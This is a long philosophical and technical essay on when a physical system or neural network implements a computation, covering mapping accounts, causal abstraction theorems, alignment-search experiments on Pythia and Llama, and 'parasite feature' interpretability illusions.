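Their main example is an imaginary plankton with two light receptors. It drifts when neither receives light, swims upwards when both receive bright light, and moves sideways otherwise. This is the three-range circuit again, with light and movement in place of voltages. If the plankton finds food near the surface, the relevant behaviour is swimming upwards, which happens only when both receptors receive bright light, so its visual system computes AND. If it has to get away from competitors, moving sideways is as good as moving upwards.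 It moves whenever either receptor receives any light, so in that context the same system computes OR.

On this view, researchers should look inside the system first and appeal to its surroundings only if several descriptions still fit. Sometimes another part of the plankton determines which description is right. For example, if that part responds only to upward movement, it uses AND, and researchers don't need to appeal to food.

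The appeal to functions also allows us to say that a system has made a mistake. If the plankton swims to the surface in complete darkness, Fresco and colleagues say that its visual system has miscomputed. The commuting condition alone implies only that the system does not implement the procedure. The leaky circuit described earlier fails to implement the evidence counter under its original map, but someone who knew what it was for could add that it is a faulty evidence counter.

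The proposal may seem to reintroduce representation and so restate Shagrir's view, because many philosophers explain representation in terms of biological functions. Fresco and colleagues reply that hearts, wings and legs have functions without representing anything, and that most theories of representation require a further condition, such as a sender and a receiver of signals.

The drawback of the view is that two physically identical systems can compute different things. According to Fresco and colleagues, if some of the plankton drift to another continent, where the visual system's output no longer contributes to their survival, the system stops computing AND, although nothing inside the plankton has changed. They also consider a part that appears by chance and uses the visual system's output in the OR way. Because the new part has no evolutionary history, the visual system does not yet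 have the function of computing OR.

Fresco and colleagues accept both results. These results would be very strange in an account of what a system would do, since the plankton on the two continents respond to light in the same way, but they are easier to accept in an account of what the system is for. Fresco and colleagues say that the physical structure supports both AND and OR, and that its function determines which one it computes.

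### States that belong to the system itself

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, June 2026) defines implementation much as the commuting condition does. It then defines a stronger relation, intrinsic realization, which does not depend on evolutionary history but does require the states to be the system's own. Every group of physical states that counts as one abstract state must affect how the system behaves when somebody disturbs it.

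Their formal definition has five parts. Physical causes within the system must produce the transitions between groups. Interventions must change the groups in a lawful way, and renaming variables must not affect the structure. The groups must be identified by their causal role, not by a meaning that an observer gives them. Finally, the present group, the intervention and the input must together determine the next group. The leaky circuit did not meet this last requirement under its original map.

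The definition covers only admissible interventions and readouts, meaning manipulations and measurements that belong to the system's own physical organisation. Kanai and Ma illustrate the definition with a system that has two internal bits, x and y, and an input bit u. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if the old x and u differ and 0 otherwise. The output is x. One device keeps x and y in two registers and updates them repeatedly. A second device has no loops and contains a separate part for each bit's value at each step, up to some final step. A third is a table that lists the output for every input history.

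Up to that final step, the three devices give the same outputs for the same inputs. To separate them, suppose that every bit starts at 0 and every input is 0, so the output stays at 0. If an experimenter holds the first device's y register at 1, the output becomes 1 at the next step and stays there. In the second device, no single part represents y at every step. If she sets one of its y parts to 1, the output becomes 1, then 0, then 1 again. To get the same effect as holding the register, she must set all the later y parts too. The third device, the table, may have nothing that corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma conclude that the second and third devices do not realize the same intrinsic structure as the first, despite the matching outputs.

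This result depends heavily on what counts as admissible. The previous account of causal models gave the evidence counter's voltage a separate variable for each moment. If we describe the first device that way, its variables match the second device's parts one by one. The two devices count as different only because Kanai and Ma treat a lasting change to one register as a single intervention, but not the matching set of changes to many parts. This distinction has a physical basis, since the register is one thing that persists. But someone who thinks only the pattern of causes over time matters will not find that decisive.

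Kanai and Ma conclude that if a system's conscious properties depend only on its intrinsic causal-computational organisation, then any other system with the same organisation has the same conscious properties, whether it is biological, artificial or a simulation. They don't claim that consciousness does depend on this organisation, or that any existing computer has the organisation of a conscious brain. A film of a brain, a stored map of its connections and a table of its outputs don't meet their condition of having the same organisation as the brain.

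They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. It is useful because it shows that a critic must name some structure that matters for consciousness and that the simulation lacks. Saying that simulated water makes nothing wet isn't enough. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the intrinsic causal power of a physical substrate, name causal structure. They analyse a digital computer's hardware and argue that it can simulate another system perfectly without having the same causal structure. Kanai and Ma answer that treating the hardware elements as the basic units is itself a choice made from outside the system.

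Kanai and Ma's own five conditions leave a similar choice open. In the circuit with three ranges, each of the three groupings determines its own next state, and the conditions give no obvious reason to prefer one. They call this the grain-selection problem and say they have not solved it. For the simpler gate, the condition about renaming implies that AND and OR are the same structure, so on this point they side with Piccinini against Shagrir.

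### Implementation as a human convention

Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, keeps the simple mapping account and accepts the conclusion Putnam and Searle drew from it, that nearly every system implements nearly every procedure. He argues that none of the proposed restrictions is necessary for implementation in general.

Schweizer argues against the requirement of a causal pattern. He describes a person who uses a pencil to work through a small Turing machine, an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The machine adds 1 to a number. The person starts with two 1s on the tape, sketches the tape after every step, and ends with three 1s. No sketch directly causes the next one, yet the sequence is correct, and Schweizer says that its correctness is all we need to know. When he marks a proof in a logic exam, he checks whether each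 line follows the rules and doesn't ask what caused the student to write it.

A defender of the causal requirement can reply that the person is part of the system. The person draws each sketch because of what the previous one shows, and would have drawn something else if the previous one had been different. Schweizer also counts a typed copy of the sequence as an implementation, but the copy lacks this dependence, so it seems more natural to call it a record of a computation.

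Schweizer's argument against counterfactual requirements starts from a pocket calculator that accepts numbers of up to six digits. The calculator cannot add a million to a million, and no physical device could handle every input that an abstract adder accepts. He therefore thinks the number of unused inputs a device must be able to handle depends on what people want the device for. This is a serious problem for procedures with unlimited inputs, but less serious for a procedure like the evidence counter, whose table has only ten entries, because a system either matches them all or does not.

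Schweizer holds that computational descriptions impose a standard for how a system should behave. A laptop on fire still obeys the laws of physics, but it no longer runs its word processor as it should. The laws provide no sense in which it has gone wrong, so he concludes that the standard comes from people. He rejects the appeal to evolution because natural selection is also a causal process and does not intend anything.

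Schweizer denies that there is any fact, independent of human purposes, about whether a system implements a procedure. But once people have adopted a map, whether the system's transitions conform to it is a factual matter, just as anybody who knows the rules of chess can check whether a move was legal. An engineer who uses high voltage for 1 has an AND gate, and she can be wrong about whether it works.

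Schweizer also distinguishes useful maps from useless ones and treats predictive success as objective. The usual map for a laptop lets people predict its later states and learn new results. A map fitted to a stone after the event provides only the information its maker put into it.

On this view, if running the right program were enough for having a mind, which things have minds would be a matter of convention. Schweizer avoids this by denying that running a program is ever enough. A decision theory that requires an agent to consider every system running the agent's algorithm faces a similar problem, because there would be no fact about which systems those are until somebody chose a map.

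### Two accounts that require less

Frances Egan holds that a causal mapping is sufficient for a system to compute a mathematical function, and she requires neither representation of the surroundings nor a biological function. In her *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, a computational model maps the system's physical states to the function's arguments and values, and the states that realize the arguments must always cause the system to enter the state that realizes the value. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* gives the example of a system that adds, in which groups of neurons firing might be mapped to addends and sums. We can then say that the states represent numbers, but Egan regards this as a trivial consequence of the mapping and not an extra condition.

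In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies separate two steps in Egan's account. A realization function picks out the relevant physical structures, which Egan calls vehicles, and an interpretation function assigns mathematical values to them. In the gate, the first step groups voltages into low and high, and the second assigns 0 and 1 to those groups.

Egan's view seems to imply that the gate computes both AND and OR. She has dismissed deviant mappings as explaining nothing, but Shagrir replies that each of these mappings explains the behaviour of one of the robot arms. If Egan says that AND and OR are just two descriptions of one causal organisation, then the mathematical values play no role in the theory, although she counts them as part of it. Shagrir writes that she has yet to answer this.

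Other critics question whether the vehicles are as real as Egan claims. According to Egan's *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Mace and Roskies argue that neuroscientists can't identify vehicles without first assigning them a content, such as a feature of a stimulus. Egan agrees that researchers have to look for activity that correlates with a variable of this kind. But that is how they find a vehicle, and it doesn't follow that the content is part of what makes it a vehicle.

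Michael Kirchhoff objects that computational models idealize noisy brains too much to be literally true of them. Frances Egan answers that a model can be approximately true, and that by Kirchhoff's reasoning laptops wouldn't compute either. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff grants that the models are approximately true but still denies that the idealization is compatible with realism about vehicles.

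Rescorla also rejects any general requirement of representation or biological function. He holds that a system implements a model if and only if the model accurately describes it. The system must be able to enter every state in the model and receive every input, and it must reliably make the transitions that the model specifies. If the model has a starting state, the system must also begin there unless something interferes or breaks.

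This is not always a weaker requirement than matching causal structure, because a model can specify what its states are as well as how they change. Rescorla imagines an architect who orders an elevator built to the four-state table described earlier. The engineer installs a stationary box with the right buttons, a door and a red light that goes on and off exactly when the elevator should have changed floors. The box has the same causal pattern as the model, but it cannot implement the model, which includes the state "on the second floor". Rescorla finds the same kind of model in robotics. The program of a self-driving car called Junior includes states, such as stopping before a U-turn, that only something that drives can enter.

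The same applies to decision procedures. If "accept" in the evidence counter is just a label for an output, a green lamp is enough. If it means that a factory accepts a shipment, the circuit has to be connected to something that accepts shipments. We can then no longer choose the map f freely, because the procedure itself determines which physical states count.

Some models involve representation. Rescorla's example is a machine that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by following instructions that refer to numbers and remainders. Other models specify only a pattern, such as his example with n abstract states, which takes no inputs and cycles through the states forever. He concedes for the sake of argument that the right causal pattern is enough to implement this model, so by Chalmers's reasoning anything that contains a reliable clock implements it. Rescorla's account protects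 against unwanted implementations only when the model specifies something about what its states are.

On Rescorla's account, what the gate implements would depend on how the model is specified. If the values in a table for AND are bare labels, the table has the same structure as the table for OR, and the gate implements both. The labels can't be chosen freely when the model specifies high output only if both inputs are high.

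Rescorla agrees with Schweizer that people's practices matter, but he gives them a smaller role. A model is a mathematical object, and it describes something only when people use it that way, just as the words of a recipe have meaning only in a language. Once the words have their meaning, it is an objective question whether a cook has added the salt. For Rescorla, then, practice fixes what the model requires, whereas Schweizer thinks that human purposes also decide which of the countless available mappings deserve attention.

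Rescorla does not try to define implementation in simpler terms, and he takes for granted our ability to tell which states a model describes. A critic could complain that this leaves the hard part unexplained, especially for a brain, where nobody agrees in advance on what the states are. He grants that some scientists use "implementation" for the purely structural relation, but insists that roboticists and engineers need a relation that requires more than matching structure.

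## Is the criterion too permissive? Results from artificial neural networks

Putnam's rock and Chalmers's input memory met loose versions of the commuting condition, so philosophers also required separate parts and correct behaviour under intervention. Experiments on artificial neural networks can test whether those requirements are strict enough. So far, the answer depends mostly on which alignment maps researchers allow. If they allow any reversible map, a network counts as implementing every algorithm for the task it solves. Linear maps are much more restrictive, but they can still make a network appear to use a variable that it doesn't use.

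### Any network and any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues start with a network and any algorithm for the task that the network performs. They prove that, under five assumptions, some alignment map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. The match covers every interchange intervention, including those that use values produced by earlier interventions, so the interchange-intervention accuracy would be 100 per cent. The assumptions are:

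1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended. Sentences and digital images qualify, but lists of arbitrary real numbers do not.
2. No two inputs lead to the same hidden state in any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual type of language model, almost surely have this property before training, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic.
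3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that makes the network clearly prefer it. Language models can violate this in theory, because they choose among a very large number of words, but it seems to hold in practice.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables needs a neuron of its own, in the right order, and every layer needs at least one neuron to spare.
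5. The network solves the task. If it got an input wrong, its output would differ from the algorithm's before anyone intervened.

None of these assumptions concerns how the network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It starts with the hidden states that can occur without an intervention in that layer, and re-describes them so that each coordinate alone uniquely encodes the whole state. There are enough real numbers to do this because the states are countable. Since the layer keeps all the information about the input, any one coordinate determines the value of every variable the algorithm could have computed by that layer.

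A swap puts one input's code into another input's run. This produces a mixture of codes that normally doesn't occur, so the proof can assign it any hidden state. It assigns an unused one at which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap. Such a state is always available, because a network that gives an answer by a clear margin at one hidden state also gives that answer at all the states close to it.

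The same-or-different task with four binary inputs shows how little the network needs to contribute. One algorithm for the task has a single internal variable, which is 1 when the first pair of inputs matches. We can number the 16 possible combinations of inputs from 0 to 15 by reading each as a four-digit binary number. If a hidden layer has two neurons, the map can re-describe the hidden state for combination n as the pair (n, n). The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable, whose value we find by checking whether the first two binary digits of n are equal.

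Suppose the base is (1, 1, 1, 1), number 15, and the source is (1, 0, 1, 1), number 11. Swapping the first coordinate gives (11, 15). The source's first pair differs, so the algorithm's variable becomes 0. The base's last pair still matches, so the algorithm's answer is 0. The map therefore turns (11, 15) back into some hidden state for which the network outputs 0. There are 16 × 16 − 16 = 240 mixed pairs, and whoever writes the map has to run the algorithm to fill in each one.

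Interventions were supposed to stop a map from doing the computation itself, as the map that counted the leaky circuit's pulses did. They fail here because the experimenter uses the map both to read the hidden state and to write the altered state back. When she writes it back, the map can insert whatever state produces the right answer.

The construction resembles Chalmers's system of regions that copy one another, but it would not outgrow the universe, because one neuron can store any amount of information in a real number with unlimited digits. Networks on actual computers use numbers with limited digits. A 16-bit number, for example, has only 65,536 possible values, too few to give every sentence its own code. The theorem is therefore about idealized networks and doesn't guarantee that a perfect map exists for actual ones. Mallah's rule against parts that reveal too much about the past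 would also count against the map, since each coordinate reveals the entire input.

The theorem is still a serious problem for anyone who thinks that correct behaviour under intervention is enough for a network to implement an algorithm. If all maps are allowed, the only remaining restriction is that the algorithm must give the same outputs as the network. "This network implements that algorithm" then means no more than "this network solves the task", at least for networks that satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

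### Aligning networks that have learned nothing

A proof that a map exists doesn't imply that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to look for three kinds of map. An identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and the search only chooses which of them to group. A linear map is essentially a rotation. A non-linear map is a neural network whose calculation can be run backwards, and adding layers or neurons makes it more powerful.

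Their first network had three layers of 16 neurons and got more than 99 per cent of same-or-different questions right. The objects it compared were lists of four real numbers, so the assumption that inputs are countable does not hold. They tested the same three algorithms as the researchers who introduced the search.

The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the scores for the two algorithms that have variables for matching pairs fell substantially in the third layer, as they had in the original study. A researcher might conclude from this drop that the network works out the relations early and no longer represents them separately by the third layer. With the non-linear map, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer gave this evidence about where the network represents the relations.

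The algorithm that stores the first object stayed at about 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. Further tests suggested that the hidden states did contain the object's identity and that the non-linear map was too weak to use it. Geiger and colleagues emphasize how hard it was to find the maps whose existence the theorem guarantees, which is a fair description of this algorithm but not of the other two.

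The search also worked on an untrained version of the network with random weights. The most powerful map reached over 80 per cent for the algorithm that compares both pairs. During training, simpler maps gradually caught up.

A second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can examine at many stages of training. In the name-tracking task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other name.

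Sutter and colleagues tested models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only those with 160 million and 410 million learned the task. Before training, the non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with models of all sizes, even though their weights were random. After full training, the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters still couldn't do the task, and the map aligned the algorithm with them only partly. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of these small models become harder for the map to tell apart late in training.

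The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers eventually reached a perfect score. Linear maps came close only once training had finished, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A random network can't have learned to track names, so the map must have learned to extract the names from the hidden state and choose a new state that makes the network output the right one. The scores come from sentences that the search had not used, so the maps had not just memorized individual examples. But when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, it scored low.

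Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A network might encode a variable in a way that only a complicated map can recover, so researchers could miss a real mechanism if they ban such maps. But if they allow them, a high score is no longer good evidence that the network has the mechanism.

### Linear maps and parasite features

Restricting the search to linear maps would exclude the map in the proof, but *Parasite Features*, by some of the same researchers, argues that this restriction is not enough.

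Their thought experiment starts with a competent English language model in which a direction in the hidden state controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and moving along it changes those neurons together. They then add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but has no effect on anything later, so the model's output stays the same. They ask whether the enlarged model implements an algorithm in which the subject's gender determines the verb's number, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

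Let g be the value of the extra neuron, and let n be the model's position along the direction that controls the verb. The verb is plural when n is positive and singular when n is negative. Both subjects are singular, so suppose n is −0.5 for both. The map rotates n and g by 45 degrees, giving the new coordinates u = n + g and v = n − g, apart from a constant factor. The experimenter swaps u and keeps v.

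| Hidden state | g | n | u | v | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | is |
| Woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| Man, with u from woman | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |
| Woman, with u from man | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | is |

Putting the woman's u into the man's run changes the verb to "are", as the strange algorithm requires. The original model contains no path from gender to the verb. The map created this path by combining a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

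In this example, comparing ordinary outputs would expose the mistake, because the model writes "is" after both subjects when nobody intervenes. The problem is more serious when the algorithm's ordinary answers are correct.

The researchers also prove a general theorem. If a network has a direction that separates two classes of input and another that steers the output, and the classes are clustered tightly enough, some reversible linear map will connect the two. The condition on clustering follows from how far a swap has to move the hidden state. Suppose that the output flips once the state passes a distance t on either side of zero along the steering direction, and that no state is normally further than m from zero. A swap between classes may then have to move a state by m + t. The two classes are at least 2d apart along the separating direction, so the map must multiply differences along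 that direction by

k = (m + t) / 2d.

The factor k also multiplies the differences within each class. If two inputs of the same class differ by at most w, swapping one for the other moves the state by up to kw, and this movement must not change the output. The theorem therefore requires kw to be smaller than the shortest distance from any normal state to a threshold. In the table, all subjects of the same gender have the same g, so w is 0 and the condition holds easily.

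Nothing in this condition requires the network to connect the two directions itself. The researchers prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

### Verbs and carried digits

*Parasite Features* reports two main experiments on ordinary language models, without any artificial neurons. Both used a map slightly more powerful than a rotation. The map rotates the hidden state and then applies any reversible linear function to the first two coordinates. The experimenter then swaps the first coordinate.

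The first experiment tested the strange agreement rule on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, which handles normal gender and number agreement well. The search found maps that let the gender of one sentence's subject strongly influence the number of the verb in another. Rotations alone had some effect but were less reliable.

The researchers then moved hidden states to many points in the two-dimensional space that the map had found and recorded how the verb changed. Masculine and feminine subjects were separated along one diagonal, while the verb changed from singular to plural along the other. When the researchers repeated this for the real rule, that a verb agrees with its subject in number, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, so one direction could both separate the subjects and change the verb.

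No linguist would propose the strange rule, so the researchers consider that parasite harmless. The second experiment concerns a variable that people had seriously proposed. When adding two-digit numbers by hand, we carry a one if the last digits add up to more than 9. In a benchmark for interpretability research, researchers had suggested that language models might also have a variable for the carry. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, answers over 99 per cent of such sums correctly, but earlier searches using rotations had not found the variable in it.

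For example, suppose the base sum is 27 + 64 = 91, where we carry a one, and the source sum is 18 + 11 = 29, where we don't. Giving the base the source's carry should reduce the answer to 81. With the slightly more powerful map, such swaps succeeded in many layers. A researcher who had failed with rotations might easily conclude that they had found the missing variable.

The two-dimensional picture, however, looked like that of the strange agreement rule. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from those without, and the answer changed by 10 along the other. To test whether Llama needed these two dimensions to add, the researchers removed them from the twentieth layer and ran the rest of the model. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions instead gave an average accuracy of 99.12 ± 0.13 per cent over ten trials.

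Llama therefore hardly needs these dimensions for addition, even though they can be used to control its answers. But the drop of 0.3 points is more than twice the margin for random removals, so the dimensions may contribute a little. The researchers also point out that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop doesn't prove that a part was unused.

The interpretation as a parasite is more convincing because the researchers could also link the difference between sums with and without a carry to changes in the answer other than 10. No sensible method of addition would use a carry that way, and a map that can link the same distinction to many different outputs gives little evidence about which output the network links it to. Llama may still have a carry variable, encoded in a way that a linear map can't isolate.

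### The dispute about interpretability illusions

Parasite features are part of a longer dispute. According to *Parasite Features*, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that swaps can create "interpretability illusions". Their cases involve two directions. The first separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, like the added gender neuron. The second can change the output but is dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary with the inputs in normal operation. A swap along a line between the two activates the dormant direction.

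Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in the same year that a swap can be faithful even if it uses a direction that has no effect on the output. Suppose that a plural subject raises the values of two neurons, and later layers read only the second. The network's representation of "plural" then involves both neurons. Swapping both values therefore copies what the network does, and including the first neuron doesn't make the swap less faithful.

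This is a good reply to the claim that using an ignored direction is itself a sign of illusion. It works less well against parasites, which are faulty because the map connects two things the network processes independently. The separating direction may represent something the network uses for another purpose, as real language models use gender to choose pronouns. The steering direction need not be dormant either, because plural subjects activate the direction that controls the verb. The researchers therefore treat the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case of parasite features.

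The weak point in this account is the word "independently". The researchers say independence is difficult to define for a neural network, and offer two signs of it instead. One is that the two features are unrelated in the subject matter, as gender and verb number are. The other is that moving along the separating direction doesn't change where the output flips. They regard each sign as generally sufficient but not necessary. The first sign doesn't help much with the carry, which is related to the tens digit.

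A different problem is that several explanations may fit the same network. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by Méloux and colleagues showed that more than one algorithm can align with one network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. Parasites can add competing explanations, but an explanation with no competitors could still be parasitic. Multiple alignment is also sometimes harmless, as with the two compatible algorithms for the same-or-different task.

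### Requiring simple maps

Many researchers would respond to these results by accepting only simple maps. Geiger and colleagues mention a common argument in neuroscience for preferring linear maps, which is that if a linear function can extract some information from neural activity, the next part of the system can probably extract it easily too. The Pythia results also give this preference some support, since the linear scores rose with the model's ability while the most powerful map scored well throughout.

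Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they cannot formalize it. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

Some networks also use representations that a linear map can't separate. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position. They knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to encode a variable of an algorithm non-linearly. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A rule that allowed only linear maps might suit some networks but not others.

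A compromise would be to allow complicated maps but weigh their accuracy against their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's hidden states. They proposed measuring how easily a probe can memorize arbitrary labels, or how long a description it needs, but never agreed on a solution. Even a perfect measure of complexity would not be enough, because the map in the gender example is a simple rotation.

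### Testing maps on new inputs

Another response is to require that a map work in situations the search did not cover. This requirement rules out the Pythia map, which failed on new names, and the maps for a random version of Alpaca, which failed in new settings. The map in the theorem's proof has a separate entry for each combination, so nobody could learn the whole map from a sample.

Geiger and colleagues turn this response into a prediction. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation. If she runs the algorithm that compares the pairs separately, and she can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should be able to do the task with arrows too. If she can't, the algorithm doesn't describe her competence.

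"Functional commutation" also cites a 2025 study in which Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to find variables in language models. These variables helped them predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task, including some that would mislead other methods. For instance, a question about whether a price lies between two others can use Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the models were right when they had correctly matched the new question to the old pattern. Such predictions are much better evidence for an explanation than another high score on familiar questions, because they show that the map helps to predict what the network does when nobody intervenes.

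A test on new inputs is stronger the more those inputs differ from the old ones. The maps for random networks did well on fresh examples drawn from the same source as the old ones, but parasites can pass such tests too. The maps for verbs and carried digits worked on held-out examples, and if a direction separates masculine from feminine subjects in general, it will probably separate new ones as well. A test like Huang and colleagues' should be harder for a parasite to pass, since a variable that the network doesn't use gives no obvious reason to expect success on one new question and failure on another.

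### Requiring the parts to do their work normally

The removal test on Llama suggests a more direct requirement: the parts matched to the algorithm must perform their functions when nobody intervenes. This addresses the problem with parasite features, because the two directions are connected only during a swap. It also fits what people usually mean by saying that a system runs an algorithm.

The requirement is hard to test. If a network has two copies of a variable, removing one may change nothing even though the network normally uses both. Removal can also reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to the variable, so the researchers compared the result with random removals. They could not apply the test to the strange agreement rule because the Pythia model doesn't follow that rule.

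Checking whether a swap puts the network into a state it could reach by itself would exclude the wrong cases, though it seems easier. It would exclude the map in the theorem's proof, which is designed to send mixtures to unused hidden states, but it may not exclude a parasite, because a swap that makes the verb plural may leave the network in a state much like those that real plural subjects produce.

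Mallah's limits on information have a similar gap. In the gender example, u takes one value for men and another for women, so it carries exactly as much information as the variable it should represent. The problem is how u affects the verb, which rules about the information in u can't detect.

### Accepting a minimal notion of implementation

Geiger and colleagues instead accept the theorem's conclusion. In their view, the theorem gives a method for controlling the network. Someone with the map could use the algorithm to predict the result of every permitted intervention, and could change one variable without disturbing the others. If causal explanation is about control and what would happen if things were different, it is hard to see what this explanation lacks. Anyone who wants to exclude strange maps must therefore appeal to something else, such as what the states represent or which groupings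 of them are natural.

Geiger and colleagues propose to keep this minimal notion of implementation and to ask separately whether a true claim of implementation explains anything. Many people feel, for example, that a circuit that computes its answer directly from all four inputs doesn't really compare the two pairs separately, even if a change of variables makes it match an algorithm that does. Geiger and colleagues think this feeling reflects a judgement about explanation.

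Geiger and colleagues doubt that we could ask for more than the minimal notion provides for a single system with a fixed and fully known set of behaviours. But we usually see only a small sample of what a system does, we want to know how it will change with further learning, and the tasks that interest us have no precise boundaries. An algorithm is then useful if it helps us predict new behaviour. A strange map is unlikely to help, because the network will not process a new input as the map's special cases assume. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

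This division of labour is sensible for cognitive science and neural network research, where researchers usually attribute an algorithm to a system to explain or predict something. Those who adopt it can agree that the random Pythia models implement the name-tracking algorithm on the sentences tested, at least to the accuracy measured, and add that this explains nothing about the models.

The proposal works less well for questions whose answers are supposed to depend on what a system implements. If running the right program is enough for having a mind, whether a network has one can't depend on which explanations its investigators find useful. With unrestricted maps, two networks that satisfy the theorem's assumptions and always give the same outputs implement the same algorithms, so they would have the same mental life however differently they worked inside. Chalmers introduced separate components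 to avoid this result. An agent who wants to know which other systems run her decision procedure faces a similar difficulty, because the minimal notion would count any such network that always makes the same choices as she does. People who need implementation for these purposes have to defend a restriction on maps that doesn't depend on anyone's interest in prediction.

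## Is the criterion too demanding? Noise, brains and possibilities that never occur

So far the main worry has been that too many systems meet the criterion. People who study brains tend to worry that too few will. Neurons are noisy, so a condition that must hold for every state and every input will probably never hold exactly. It is also harder to overwrite a chosen internal value in a brain than in an artificial network, which makes it hard to tell whether the condition holds even roughly. Some philosophers also find it absurd that a person's current experience could depend on how her brain would have responded to something that never happened.

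### Measuring how far a system falls short

Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern replace the yes-or-no condition with a distance in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. Their running example is the Pacific climate. A detailed model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures at many places. A simpler model has one variable for the overall wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern, which can take the value "El Niño". A researcher can set the winds in the detailed model, work out the temperatures and then summarize them. Or she can summarize the winds first and use the simpler model to predict the temperature pattern. In practice the two results are close but don't always agree.

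Let u stand for the outside circumstances, i for an intervention on the detailed model L, and τ and ω for the same maps as before. If both models face the same circumstances, the error is

e(u, i) = distance between τ(Run(L_i, u)) and Run(H_ω(i), u).

The strictest measure is the largest error over all circumstances and interventions. If this error is at most α, the simpler model H is an approximate abstraction of L to within α. When α is 0, this is the exact condition. Researchers who know how probable the circumstances are can instead average the error over them, or calculate how often the error is large enough to matter. Both measures still use the intervention that gives the worst result.

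The choice of measure can change which of two systems looks better. Suppose two evidence counters have different faults, and the distance between two counts is their difference.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | After any signal, the count is one step off 4% of the time | Always right, except that a count of +2 jumps to −2 after 1% of signals |
| Largest error | 1 | 4 |
| Average error for the worst intervention | 0.04 | 0.04 |
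| Chance of an error of 2 or more | 0% | 1% |

The averages are equal, but circuit A would be better for a factory that must never reverse a decision. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern let whoever uses the model choose the distance function, since one researcher may care about a variable that another ignores. This is sensible for modelling but awkward for anyone who wants implementation to be independent of people's interests, because the same brain could come close to a procedure on one measure and not on another.

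They also consider the different ways of carrying out one intervention. Someone could bring a room to an average of 70°F by heating it evenly, or by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. If the heater has a fan, the second way hardly ever happens. They therefore let researchers weight each detailed intervention by how likely it is, and average over the ways of setting the simpler variable. The circuit that misfires only at 13 mV would score well on this measure if technicians nearly always charge it to about 10 mV. The same applies to brains, where many firing patterns might represent the same amount of evidence and an electrode can produce patterns that never occur naturally. The drawback is that the answer now depends partly on how people intervene.

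### Procedures that copy the mistakes

Suppose a worn evidence counter ignores negative signals when its count is +1. It matches nine of the ten entries in the original table, but all ten in another table where a negative signal leaves a count of +1 unchanged. By every measure above, the second procedure fits better, with a distance of zero. Most people would still call the circuit a faulty counter rather than a perfect implementation of a procedure nobody intended.

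Saul Kripke raised this difficulty in 1982 about people as well as machines. Someone who makes regular mistakes in addition is disposed to give certain wrong answers, so her dispositions fit some peculiar function better than they fit addition.

A procedure that reproduces the system's mistakes doesn't always exist. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern give an example in which no change to the simpler model's equations would make the match exact, and the same was true of the leaky circuit under its original map. They also prove that if each variable of the simpler model corresponds to its own group of detailed variables, we can always change the *detailed* model's equations so that the simpler model becomes an exact abstraction of it. The changed model doesn't necessarily describe the system in good working order, because the theorem holds however bad the original match was, and the changed model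 need not behave much like the real system. The theorem therefore doesn't help us decide which procedure the system is failing to run correctly.

One could prefer the simpler procedure and tolerate a few errors. This works if we write the counter's rule as "add or subtract 1 until you reach 2 or −2", because describing the mistake then takes an extra clause, but not if we write the rule as a table, which has ten entries with or without the mistake. One could also find and repair the worn part, then see what the circuit does. But an engineer who wanted the odd behaviour might "repair" the circuit so that it ignored positive signals at −1 too. Fresco and colleagues avoid the problem by appealing to what the system is for, and it is hard to see how a purely structural account could do the same.

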